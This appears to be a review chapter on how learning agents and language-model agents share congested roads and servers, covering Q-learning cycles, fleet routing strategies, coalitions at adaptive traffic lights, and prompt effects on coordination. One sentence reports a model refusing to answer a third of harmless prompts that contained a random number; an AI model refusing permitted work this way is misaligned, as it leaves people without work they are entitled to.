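Agents that train independently can also do better than theory predicts. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025), 100 agents played Braess's network for 100,000 rounds. Each agent tried to minimize only its own travel time and couldn't communicate or see what the others chose.

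The agents used Q-learning in its simplest form. Each keeps one estimate of the travel time for each route, and after a trip it corrects the estimate for the route it has just used:

new estimate = old estimate + α · (latest travel time − old estimate).

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest trip. In 99% of rounds an agent takes the route with the lowest estimate, and otherwise it picks a route at random.

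In Braess's network, a trip over the added link, or shortcut, takes 1 + c when a share c of the agents uses it. A trip on either outer route takes 1 + u + c when a share u uses that route, so the shortcut is always at least as quick. The travel time is again 2 at equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum.

The agents went round in cycles instead of settling at the equilibrium. The average travel time dropped suddenly towards 1.5, rose slowly towards 2, and dropped again. This happens because the agents' estimates are out of date. Suppose 80% of the agents are on the shortcut and 10% on each outer route, so that the shortcut takes 1.8 and the outer routes 1.9. Many agents on the shortcut still estimate 1.7 for an outer route, because that is how long it took when they last used it. An agent that switched alone would take 1.9. But if half the agents on the shortcut switch in the same round and divide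 evenly, the outer routes do take 1.7, and the average for everyone falls from 1.82 to 1.58. Over the following rounds, agents that happen to try the shortcut find it quicker and stay there, until crowding makes it slower than their old estimates for the outer routes.

Economists see similar cycles in pricing, where firms undercut each other little by little until one raises its price sharply. They often regard these cycles as collusion. The agents in Braess's network, though, had no record of each other's choices, so they could not have made an agreement or punished another agent for breaking one, and the benefit came from the delay in their learning.

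For the same reason, agents with more information did worse. When they updated their estimates for the routes they hadn't taken as quickly as for the ones they had, the cycles disappeared and travel times rose towards the equilibrium. A status page that showed every AI agent the current delay on every server might have a similar effect.

Travel times were lowest when all the agents had a learning rate of about 0.6 to 0.8. But if all the others use 0.6, a designer who controls only one agent does best to give it a rate of about 0.01, because slow learning averages out the fluctuations that the others cause. If all the others learn slowly, a fast learner does better. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that designers who each look after their own agent would end up with a mixture of rates and little or no gain over the equilibrium. The gain is therefore more likely to last where a single operator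 sets the rate for all the agents.

### Faster and slower learners

Unequal learning rates also affect who gets the short trips. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) placed 100 Q-learning agents at each of the two starting points in a version of Braess's network. They kept the average learning rate at 0.2 and let one group learn up to five times as fast as the other.

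The price of learning, a measure for following the agents while they learn, is the expected total travel cost at a given moment divided by the cost at the system optimum. The price of anarchy is the same ratio, but calculated only for the worst equilibrium.

When both groups learned equally fast, their travel times were about the same. With unequal rates, the faster group had shorter trips once the shortcut was open and kept this advantage through the 10,000-round run. The price of learning was similar in both cases, so recording only total travel time would have hidden the inequality.

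A simplified model of the Amsterdam metro gave more varied results. Its passengers travel from the west or the east of the city to the central station, and selfish choices cause no loss at the equilibrium. In theory, the North–South line, which opened in 2018, reduces the gap in average cost between the two groups from 27 to 13.75, and a hypothetical further line would reduce it to 4.52. But on the current network, western passengers ended up worse off than at the equilibrium when eastern passengers learned faster. With the further line, some populations with unequal learning rates never became fully efficient.

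Fast learning isn't always an advantage, since in the previous experiment a slow learner did best among fast ones. The difference may come from how long agents keep exploring. Carissimo and colleagues kept random exploration constant, so the traffic never settled and slow learning worked better. Michailidis and colleagues reduced exploration over time, which may let agents that find a good route early keep it.

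### Fleets that compete for customers

A company that routes thousands of vehicles differs from a single driver because it can move many vehicles at once and knows in advance where they will go. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) uses a purely mathematical model, with no training, to analyse a company that wants as many customers as possible.

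In their example, the travel time on each of two identical roads is 1 + q, where q is the road's share of traffic. An hour in the fleet feels like 0.7 hours at the wheel to the 90% of drivers who like automated driving, and like 1.3 hours to the 10% who dislike it. If the company divides its vehicles evenly between the roads, every trip takes 1.5. That feels like 1.95 to the reluctant drivers, so they prefer to drive themselves.

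The company can keep its customers by making the roads unpredictable. Each morning it randomly picks one road for 90% of its vehicles and sends the remaining 10% down the other. The reluctant customers always get the emptier road, where a trip of 1.1 feels like 1.43. The others always get the crowded road, where a trip of 1.9 feels like 1.33. A driver who left the fleet wouldn't know which road was emptier and would need 1.5 on average, so nobody leaves. The average trip now takes 1.82, 21% longer than with an even split.

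This strategy depends on keeping the coin toss secret. A driver who could see live traffic before setting out would take the empty road and need only 1.1, which would give every customer a reason to leave. A company whose AI agents handle a large share of the requests to a few servers might have a similar advantage if other users can't see the queues.

*Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) tested randomised routing in a simulation of 200 drivers over 300 days. A single fleet that randomised its routes won more customers than one that aimed for the system optimum. Results were mixed when two fleets competed. Randomising fleets also gained lasting market share by promising travel times half as long as the best achievable average, even though drivers trusted a fleet less whenever a trip took longer than promised. The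 simulation assumes that each company knows how every driver feels about automated driving, which probably makes the randomised strategy look more effective than it would be in practice.

### Coalitions that leave an equilibrium together

An equilibrium guarantees only that no vehicle gains by switching alone, so vehicles that can communicate may still gain by switching together. Game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no group can make all its members better off by switching together.

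*Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong* (Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski, 2025) gives an example with 15 cars, ten of them automated, and two routes that meet at a traffic light. At first all the cars take the shorter route, which is both an equilibrium and the system optimum. But the light adapts to traffic, so once at least two cars use the longer route, that route's green phase grows from 19 to 31 seconds and the shorter route's shrinks from 21 to 9.

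Three automated cars can exploit this by switching together, which shortens their trips from 58, 59 and 59 seconds to 52, 52 and 57. Another automated car, which stays on the shorter route, then takes 77 seconds instead of 27, and the average trip for the ten automated cars rises from 48.3 seconds to 56.6. That car can then cut its trip to 53 seconds by joining the three.

Cars that wouldn't gain by switching routes alone can all gain by switching together only if the light is adaptive. With a fixed light, extra cars can only slow a route down, so the last car in the group would travel at least as fast if it switched alone. If switching alone doesn't shorten its trip, switching with the group can't either. In computing, a service that adds machines once demand passes a threshold might create the same opportunity for a group of agents.

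Psarou and colleagues found the coalition by checking all 1,024 combinations of choices the ten automated cars could make. Similar coalitions could form under 244 combinations of settings. This shows that such coalitions can exist, but no car learned to form one.

### Failed training or a real collective effect

A poor average after training may mean that the agents have reached a bad equilibrium, or only that they never learned the game. The easiest check is to train one agent while all the others keep their routes. If that agent still can't find the best route, the problem is in its algorithm, its reward or the information it receives. In the network with 22 drivers, a single learner found the best route but ten learning at once did not, so the problem came from simultaneous learning.

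Comparing the trained agents with simple rules is just as informative. In URB, vehicles trained with IQL and MAPPO did about as badly as vehicles on random routes in two of the three networks, so their travel times are not evidence of how capable selfish vehicles would affect a city.

The researcher can also freeze all the policies and run the usual equilibrium test, moving one vehicle at a time to each of its other routes. In St. Arnoult, testing 89 automated vehicles with three alternatives each would take 267 extra simulated days, far fewer than the 6,000 days of training. For a fleet with a shared reward, the test is whether a switch lowers the fleet's average travel time, not that of the vehicle that moves.

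Agents that aren't at an equilibrium haven't necessarily failed, though. The Q-learners in Braess's network could nearly always have gained by taking the shortcut, yet their cycles are a real collective effect. The cycles appeared in repeated runs, changed in a regular way with the learning rate, and vanished when the agents updated all their estimates equally fast. A result due to poor training is more likely to depend on the algorithm. In the network with 22 drivers, for example, replacing IQL with IPPO under the same selfish reward shortened the average trip from 68.3 to 57.4 seconds.

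### Fixed demand and frozen drivers

In URB, every driver makes the same trip at the same time each day. The researchers train the vehicles on a single morning thousands of times and then test them on it, so they can't tell from the results whether a policy would still work with 10% more traffic. Drivers also can't respond to congestion by leaving earlier, taking the bus or staying at home, although these are some of the main ways people respond to it.

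Freezing the human drivers' behavior makes training easier because fewer things change at once, but it also hides how they would react to the fleet. When Akman and colleagues let the humans in their Csömör simulation resume learning for the last 2,000 days, the malicious fleet became better at delaying them.

Psarou and colleagues found a larger effect when they let the humans change routes in the network with 22 drivers. The average trip lengthened from 57.4 to 70.1 seconds with IPPO and from 54.0 to 72.3 seconds with MAPPO, as traffic shifted away from the better equilibrium. But each human switched to the other route with 10% probability, apparently whether or not it was quicker, so the result may reflect random disturbance more than adaptation. A more realistic test would let the humans keep the learning rule they used before the automated vehicles arrived, and change the number and timing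 of trips between training and testing.

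## Replacing drivers with language-model agents

A reinforcement-learning agent may need thousands of simulated days to find a good route, but a language-model agent can choose a plausible one on the first day because its training text included plenty about roads and commuting. The model itself doesn't change from one day to the next, so the researcher has to include any information about yesterday's traffic in the agent's prompt for today.

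### One model call per driver

The two-road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues has a typical set-up. A program assigns each of the 50 drivers a road at random on the first day. After that, a language model chooses each driver's road in a separate call every morning. The program writes each driver's prompt, which contains the rules of the game, a sentence on how much the driver minds slow trips, the driver's roads and travel times from the last five days, and the day's traffic broadcast. The model replies with a road and a one-sentence reason. The program then counts the drivers on each road and works out the travel times. Drivers can't communicate. A 60-day run takes 59 × 50 = 2,950 calls.

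Each part of this set-up can affect the result, including the choice of model, how much it reasons before it answers, and the form its memory takes. In *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) gave each of 16 simulated travellers a running average for each road, in which the latest trip counted for 20%, instead of a list of past trips. Their prompt also asked the model to think step by step and to consider less explored routes, wording that probably encourages agents to switch.

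Wang and colleagues also gave each traveller a written profile with a name, a personality and an attitude to risk. Such profiles can strongly affect which route an agent takes. In *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026), which uses ten profiles, agents with one profile took a certain route 75% of the time, while agents with another took it 12%.

The last choice is what to broadcast to everyone. Ezaki and colleagues mainly varied this, but in every condition the prompt included an influential instruction to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information.

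### Four broadcasts

In one condition, the agents received no broadcast. In a second, they read yesterday's travel times on both roads. In a third, they read a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. In a fourth, they read the same tip with a warning that "many drivers are expected to see this same information and switch", and that the recommended road might therefore become congested.

Ezaki and colleagues ran each condition ten times using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned off. For comparison, an even split gives 60 minutes and coin-tossing gives 60.8.

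| Broadcast | Average travel time | Drivers changing roads each day | Drivers choosing yesterday's emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 min | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 min | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 min | 7% | 4% |

Without a broadcast, the agents switched roads together. One run began with a random split of 21:29 between the two roads, which became 29:21 on the second day. The next morning, everyone on the slower road moved to the faster one and only two of the 21 drivers already there left it, so the third day's split was 2:48. The agents knew only their own travel times, but they all reacted to a slow trip in the same way, so the congestion moved to the other road.

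Publishing the travel times made these swings smaller. The bare tip worked best, because only about half the agents followed it.

Broadcasting travel times lengthened rule-based agents' trips, although it shortened the language-model agents' trips by 25 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated drivers who keep a running estimate for each road and choose by a logit rule, much as MATSim's agents choose among their plans. These drivers' trips averaged 61 minutes without the broadcast and 91 with it, because they all chose the road that had been faster the day before. A planner who tested the broadcast only on rule-based agents would have concluded that it was harmful.

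### How the warning defeats itself

Suppose 47 drivers are on the north road and three are on the south road. The next morning's broadcast recommends the south road but warns that many drivers will switch to it. An agent that believes the warning stays on the north road because it expects the south road to fill up. Almost all the other agents read the same warning and make the same choice, so the south road stays nearly empty. The following morning, the broadcast repeats its recommendation and warning, and again few drivers switch.

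Any of the 47 agents could have saved more than an hour by switching alone, but hardly any did. When Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten runs to day 100, the crowding persisted in every population. In groups of 20, the few agents that reached the empty road had a fast trip, but almost all of them went back to the crowded road the next day.

In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This fits the explanation, but a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

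Giving the agents more evidence did not reliably help. In one variant, the history also showed which road each past broadcast had recommended. Agents could see that it was the same road every day, a strong sign that nobody was switching to it, yet their average trip lengthened to almost 100 minutes. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning shortened the average trip from 95 minutes to 86, but adding them to the tip alone lengthened it from 64 to 80 because too many agents followed the tip.

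Small changes in wording affected the average too. With a more forceful warning, the average was again almost 100 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues also tried two paraphrases of the original warning. One left the average at 95 minutes and the other lowered it to 83.

The agents were responding to each day's message rather than following a habit. On day 31 of five runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times. At least 96% of the agents chose the road that had been almost empty, so that road jammed instead and the average trip that day took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then became smaller, and the averages for days 36 to 50 were between 67 and 74 minutes. In the reverse experiment, no agent took the recommended road on the first morning with the warning.

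Warning only a minority worked better than warning everyone or no one. When 12 of 50 agents received the tip and warning and the rest received yesterday's travel times, the average travel time was 63.5 minutes. Agents that read the travel times favour the emptier road and those that read the warning avoid it, so their biases partly cancel out.

### Other models and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the tip and the warning with other models and with reasoning. The table gives the average travel time over five runs for each setting. As before, a run counts as frozen if most drivers stay on the same crowded road.

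| Model | Reasoning | Tip | Tip and warning | Frozen runs (tip / warning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 65.2 min | 94.0 min | 0 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Low | 66.9 min | 70.0 min | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Medium | 62.3 min | 74.7 min | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 67.8 min | 78.4 min | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Medium (default) | 92.4 min | 89.5 min | 5 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not requested | 85.3 min | 88.0 min | 0 / 0 |
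| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 78.1 min | 83.3 min | 0 / 0 |

The warning lengthened the average trip in every setting except GPT-6 Luna with reasoning, though by widely varying amounts. Claude and Gemini never froze, and the warning added only three to five minutes to their average trip. But only about a quarter of their agents followed even the bare tip, so their trips were already slow without the warning, and it could not lengthen them as much.

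Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini cope with the warning but hurt GPT-6 Luna, a newer model. All ten Luna runs with reasoning froze, including the five that gave the tip without the warning. In one run with the tip, 88% of Luna's stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. Luna's agents may have predicted, even without the warning, that others would follow the tip and stayed away for that reason, which doesn't help when the other drivers are copies doing the same.

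Telling the agents to choose differently from each other might not be enough either. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares models in games that reward players for giving either the same answer or different ones. Nearly all the models agreed less often when the game rewarded different answers, but the models that agreed most by default also tended to agree most when they were rewarded for differing.

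### People on the same roads

The warning did not lengthen trips when people played. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people and split them into twelve groups of 20. Each group played 40 rounds, and players earned a small bonus that depended on their own travel times. The average trip was 62.0 minutes in the six groups that saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 in the six that saw the tip and warning. The average would also be 62 minutes if everyone chose by tossing a coin. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes when they saw yesterday's travel times and 96 when they saw the tip and warning.

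The comparison is not exactly equivalent, because the people's instructions didn't ask them to think about how others would react, though many did so anyway. Of the 119 people who saw the warning and answered a questionnaire afterwards, 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster, and 47 said they usually took the other road because they expected drivers to switch. A group divided this way spreads over both roads without coordination.

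The people also differed consistently in how often they took the previously emptier road. If all players had the same underlying tendency, chance alone would give these rates a standard deviation of about 0.09. Ezaki and colleagues measured 0.25 among the people with the travel times and 0.27 with the warning. People who often took the previously emptier road in the first half usually did so in the second half too, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.81 between the halves.

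The GPT agents varied about as much as identical players would by chance, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.03. The correlations between halves were only 0.14 and 0.23, so the sentence about how much each driver minded slow trips evidently didn't create lasting differences between the agents. With the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road on fewer than one day in ten, compared with 11 of 120 people.

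Ezaki and colleagues then put people and GPT-5.4 mini agents on the same roads, again in groups of 20 and always with the tip and warning. They ran eight groups of each composition.

| Group | Everyone's average | People's average | Agents' average | People choosing the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 65% |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 83% |
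| 5 people, 15 agents | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 91% |

The people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. In the groups with 15 agents, 62% of people took it in rounds 2 to 5, and 95% did in the last ten rounds. They didn't need to know how many of the players were agents, and most had little idea. On average, they guessed that 63% were agents when the true share was a quarter, and 69% when it was three-quarters.

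Up to a point, the people's self-interest also helped the agents. With five or ten agents in the group, there were enough people to fill the road the agents avoided and keep the overall average near 60 minutes, but with 15 agents there were too few. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, for an average of 70. The observed average was 71, about as low as the people could make it unless some agents changed roads.

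Imbalance rose with the number of agents in all eight sets of groups. This gives a p-value of 0.004 if the sets are independent, but some sets shared recruitment sessions, and treating those as linked leaves too few independent comparisons for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because every group with 15 agents was more unbalanced than every group with five or ten.

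### The same game in different words

Even without a broadcast, how a prompt presents a game's history can determine how agents play. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested this over 40 rounds with 18 agents based on GPT-4o, now an old model.

In their first game, drivers choose between two routes, each with a cost of 210 plus 10 for every driver on that route. If the 18 drivers split evenly, each has a cost of 300, which is both the equilibrium and the optimum. The second game adds a zero-cost link between the routes, as in Braess's network. Using the link is always at least as good for an individual driver as not using it, but when all 18 use it, each driver's cost rises to 360.

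Goodyear and colleagues varied three features of the history they gave each agent. The history was either a full transcript of the agent's earlier exchanges or a summary, it included either everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and it reported either the agent's payoff or its regret, meaning how much more the agent would have earned on the best route. They tested all eight combinations, and the table shows the average number of drivers on the new link for some of them.

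| History in the prompt | Drivers on the link, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Transcript, everyone's choices, payoffs | 4.7 |
| Summary, everyone's choices, payoffs | 10.9 |
| Summary, own choices, payoffs | 15.9 |
| Transcript, own choices, regrets | 17.5 |
| Summary, own choices, regrets | 17.7 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 14.8 |
| Equilibrium | 18 |

The same model in the same game can therefore behave like a population that mostly ignores the link or like one almost exactly at equilibrium. Goodyear and colleagues conclude that summaries, regrets and information limited to the agent's own choices bring play closer to equilibrium and generally make it steadier. They suspect, from reading some of the agents' replies, that agents with a full transcript reacted mainly to the latest round.

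Moving closer to equilibrium doesn't always raise the agents' payoffs. Summaries raised payoffs in the two-route game because the agents stopped crowding onto one route, but generally lowered them in the game with the link because the agents found the selfish choice sooner. Clearer feedback in prompts can therefore lead AI agents into a social dilemma, so it helps to check which kind of game they are in before improving the feedback.

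The finding that agents are steadier when they see only their own choices doesn't always hold. In the two-road experiment, GPT-5.4 mini agents that knew only their own travel times had the largest swings, and publishing travel times reduced those swings. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Goodyear and colleagues' agents saw all their earlier rounds and reasoned step by step, while the GPT-5.4 mini agents saw five days and answered directly.

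*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) isolates the effect of description in a more abstract experiment, with 17 agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to move forward, stay or move back. Some populations read six numbers that summarised the positions, and others read a histogram showing how many agents were in each of 24 sections of the circle. The starting positions and movement rules were the same in both cases.

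With the six numbers, GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered at one point of the circle in all 12 runs where their choices pulled them together, but they never gathered with histograms. When each move was large, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents gathered in every run with histograms and in none with the six numbers.

Ezaki and colleagues then held 48 situations fixed and described each one to the agents in different ways. They measured the difference between the agents' choices on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference averaged 0.34 when the description changed and 0.09 when the same description was repeated. Changing only the labels on a histogram produced a difference of 0.29, and adding irrelevant text around unchanged numbers produced one of 0.41.

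These agents had no goal or memory, and they neither gained nor lost by gathering at one point, so the experiment can't show how descriptions affect congestion. But it gives a good reason to run any language-model simulation with at least two descriptions of the same state. If the result changes, it depends on the wording as well as the agents.

### Commuters who settle within a week

Other experiments have produced much steadier traffic. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, Liu, Yang and Yin (2025) had 40 language-model agents choose between two unequal roads for 20 days. One took 20 minutes plus 3 for each driver on it, and the other took 40 minutes plus 1 for each driver. On the first day everyone took the road that was faster when empty, and the trip lasted 140 minutes. After six days, 15 drivers were on that road and 25 on the other, all with 65-minute trips, and they stayed there. This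 is the user equilibrium, and it is close to the optimum, which works out at an average of 64.4 minutes.

Like the GPT-5.4 mini agents without a broadcast, these drivers knew only their own past trips. They most likely settled because their prompts included inertia, a reluctance to change plans without good reason. Liu and colleagues added it because people have it too. With inertia, only some of the drivers on a slow road switch, so the whole population doesn't move at once.

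Liu and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, a version of Vickrey's bottleneck in which 40 agents chose when to leave for work. Without the inertia, agents overreacted to delays, and the population settled more slowly or not at all. The prompt also reminded agents that other drivers were adjusting their departure times. Without that reminder, agents left earlier and earlier to avoid traffic but kept running into it. The reminder steadied these agents, although a specific forecast of what others would do had paralysed those in the two-road experiment.

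The bottleneck experiment matches theory less closely than its arrival times suggest. Liu and colleagues emphasise that arrivals were spread fairly evenly from 8:30 to 9:07, close to the equilibrium range of 8:24 to 9:04. But a bottleneck with a queue lets cars through at a steady rate whatever the drivers decide, so evenly spread arrivals are weak evidence about their choices. Departure times are a better test. At equilibrium, about 56% of drivers would leave between 8:00 and 8:15, but in the last ten days of the simulation 97% did. The agents were therefore still bunching together and probably queued for longer than they would at equilibrium.

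Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, also got stable traffic, by having a fixed formula make most of the decision. In their simulation, one language-model agent represents a whole group of similar travellers and each day judges only which routes went well. The formula then raises the share of the group on those routes, in steps that get smaller over time. Traffic came close to the user equilibrium on three road networks. When Sun and Li let language models make the whole decision on the same networks, traffic stayed unstable.

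A formula that shrinks each day's adjustments would make almost any population settle, since after enough days nobody can change much. The formula and inertia are both useful to a planner who wants language models to stand in for human commuters. Real AI agents that share a server, however, may have neither. The success of these additions suggests possible remedies, but it isn't evidence that the agents would settle without them.

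### Drivers who only decide whether to reroute

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Agent-Based Urban Mobility Simulations* (2026), Alves, Born and colleagues simulated a city in which a road closed for 50 minutes. When a driver got an alert about the closure, a language model decided only whether to keep the current route or recalculate it, and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm found any new route. In the comparison runs, a simple rule made this decision based on the driver's distance to the blockage, local congestion, time already spent travelling and trust in digital alerts.

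Alves and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each with and without a memory of earlier decisions, and ran every setting ten times. The table gives the range across these four versions.

| Blockage and number of drivers | Arrived, rule | Arrived, language models | Time stuck, rule | Time stuck, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spot, 500 | 70% | 78–90% | 15.0% | 9.4–14.2% |
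| One spot, 1,000 | 53% | 55–62% | 10.7% | 4.9–7.6% |
| Long stretches, 500 | 67% | 63–72% | 8.0% | 1.9–4.2% |
| Long stretches, 1,000 | 40% | 40–42% | 6.1% | 2.2–3.1% |

In every case, the language models reduced the share of travel time that drivers spent stuck, and with a small blockage more drivers reached their destinations. Part of the gain may come from rerouting more often. With 500 drivers and a small blockage, GPT-4o mini without memory recalculated 94% of the time, compared with 63% for the rule. A rule with a lower threshold might have done as well. But more frequent rerouting can't explain all of the gain, because Gemini with memory recalculated as often as the rule did, and 79% of its drivers arrived, compared with 70% under the rule.

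In the same setting, memory raised GPT-4o mini's arrival rate from 83% to 90% but increased the share of time spent stuck from 9.4% to 14.2%.

Agents that think alike do less harm in this simulation than in the two-road game, where 50 commuters who all give the same answer end up on the same road. If hundreds of drivers in a city all choose to recalculate, the algorithm can still send them different ways, because their starting points and destinations differ and they meet different traffic. This depends on having enough alternative routes. When the blockage covered long stretches of road, the rerouted drivers converged on the few links still open, and in three of the four versions with 500 drivers, fewer of them arrived than with the simple rule.

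## Running AI agents on shared servers and other scarce resources

A status page can be out of date, like a "closed" sign left on a reopened bridge, and an AI agent with a deadline may get only a few chances to find out. Ezaki and colleagues built their two-server experiment around this problem. Sixteen agents each have one job to finish within four rounds, and in each round an agent sends its job to server A, sends it to server B or waits. Server B can process two jobs a round. Server A is down for the first two rounds and can process six jobs a round after that. The status report describes the situation two rounds earlier, so it still shows A as down in the last two rounds, when A is working.

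Drivers could make good use of such a bridge only if one of them discovered that it was open, the others acted on that information, and they didn't all use it at once. Ezaki and colleagues test these steps separately. A program plays the opening rounds identically for every group, and then the language models take over.

### Discovering that the server works again

In the test of discovery, the program sends every agent to B for two rounds. Four jobs finish, and the other 12 agents then choose freely, just as A recovers. An agent would give up little by trying A, because if all 12 stay with B, each has only a one in six chance of success. But a success at A would help everyone, so each agent also has a reason to wait for another to try it first.

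Neither GPT-6 Luna nor Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A with the basic instructions, and a reminder about the timing of the status report didn't help. These two conditions included 1,152 decisions. The models tried A after reading a 69-word note, which explained that A might start out unavailable, could recover once and would then stay up. The note didn't include the time of the recovery.

Its effect depended heavily on the layout of the status report. With a compact layout, about 1% of agents tried A. With a longer layout that gave each server its own observation time, 58% of Luna's agents and 99% of Haiku's tried it. Both layouts contained the same out-of-date capacities.

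Agents can also learn about a recovery from each other's results. In some runs, Ezaki and colleagues showed every agent how many requests each server had received and completed in the previous round. With the basic instructions and the longer layout, Haiku's agents missed 74% of their deadlines without these counts and 20% with them, because one agent's success at A alerted the rest.

The same counts slowed the groups down when no server had failed. In all 12 groups, Luna's 16 agents all chose A first. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight still left then all went back to A. Without the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished sooner. Similarly, a traffic bulletin can help drivers find a reopened bridge one day and send them all to the same road the next.

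### Nine agents act on the same good news

For the second and third steps, the program also sends one agent to A, where it succeeds. Nine jobs remain for the last round, and A has room for six and B for two. Each group plays this round twice from the same position, once with a record of the success and once without it.

When agents had the recovery note, seeing the record raised the share choosing A by 69 percentage points for Luna and 75 for Haiku. With only the reminder, none of Haiku's agents had tried A unprompted, but all of them chose it after seeing the record. A population can therefore be very good at using a discovery that it would not have made on its own.

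Ezaki and colleagues then repeated the last round with five models and 24 groups per model. Perfectly coordinated agents would complete eight jobs, and the independent-choice benchmark is 7.40.

| Model | Jobs completed without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 |
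| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 |

Four of the models sent nearly every request to A once they had the record, so A rejected three jobs while B sat idle. Gemini's agents instead sent 147 of 216 requests to the smaller server, and nobody has explained why. Only Sol clearly did better with the record. The other models already fell short of the benchmark without it, so the record mostly changed which server was overcrowded.

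This is a coordination failure, since all nine agents choosing A isn't an equilibrium. It isn't herding in the usual sense, because the agents chose simultaneously and couldn't see each other's choices. They read identical prompts, so each choice was a separate draw from the same probabilities. Ezaki and colleagues checked this by estimating the probabilities from 11 groups and using them to predict the number of jobs completed by a twelfth. Where the choices varied, the mean error in the predicted averages was about 0.06 jobs, and the largest was 0.3.

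Sol and Opus crowded onto A even though they reasoned before answering. Telling the agents that nine of them were competing changed nothing for Haiku and had no average effect on Luna. Like the warning in the two-road experiment, this information reached every agent in the same form.

### Private numbers and common numbers

Giving the agents different information did help, even though the information was meaningless. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group got the same number, and in another, each got a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so the set of prompts was identical and only the grouping differed.

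| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents used the number to decide. In an earlier test, they never chose B when the number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. When the numbers differ, a few agents in each group go to B, which is about right. When all nine share a high number, most go to B together, and in the seven groups where this happened, only two to four jobs finished. Across all groups, Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A in both conditions (160 and 158 of 216), so a researcher who recorded only that share would have missed the difference.

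The trick doesn't work with every model. Haiku ignored the numbers, Luna nearly did, and in a separate test Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number. Haiku did spread out when the prompt explicitly sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and the others to A. It then completed 7.46 jobs on average, as did Sol. A looser rule let the agents with higher numbers choose for themselves. It backfired with Luna because more than half of those agents also chose B. Even agents that follow the rule perfectly will sometimes leave capacity idle, because how many agents draw a low number varies from group to group.

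### When crowding costs nothing

Ezaki and colleagues also varied the last round to check when sending every job to A wastes capacity. Haiku's agents chose A every time. They lost two jobs in the original setting and also when A's capacity was three instead of six. They lost none when A could finish every job in time, either because only six jobs were left or because a second round remained. Luna's agents also lost none in those two cases. Similarly, on a motorway at midnight, it doesn't matter that everyone has picked the same route.

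With the smaller capacity, the record of success raised the share of Luna's agents choosing A from 36% to 91% and reduced completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75 out of a possible five. Before announcing that a server is back, an operator should therefore compare the likely demand with the server's capacity.

### Seven small models and a few slots

In Johnson's game, seven agents each decide in every round whether to try for a slot. The number of slots ranges from one to six, and if too many agents try, all those who tried lose. The closest road equivalent is a junction that gridlocks if too many cars enter at once. The agents use six old language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

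Johnson compares five populations of increasing sophistication. In the simplest, each agent tries for a slot with a fixed probability equal to the number of slots divided by the number of agents. The second consists of identical models that adapt, the third of different models that don't adapt, and the fourth of different models that do. In the fifth, the agents also form groups, which Johnson calls tribes.

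The simplest population had the fewest overloads when there were slots for fewer than about half the agents, and the fourth and fifth populations did best when there were more. The crossover was at about the same ratio of slots to agents with 11 agents as with 15. Forming groups helped only when slots were scarce. With 15 agents, it reduced overloads by 12 percentage points when there were six slots and increased them by nine when there were ten.

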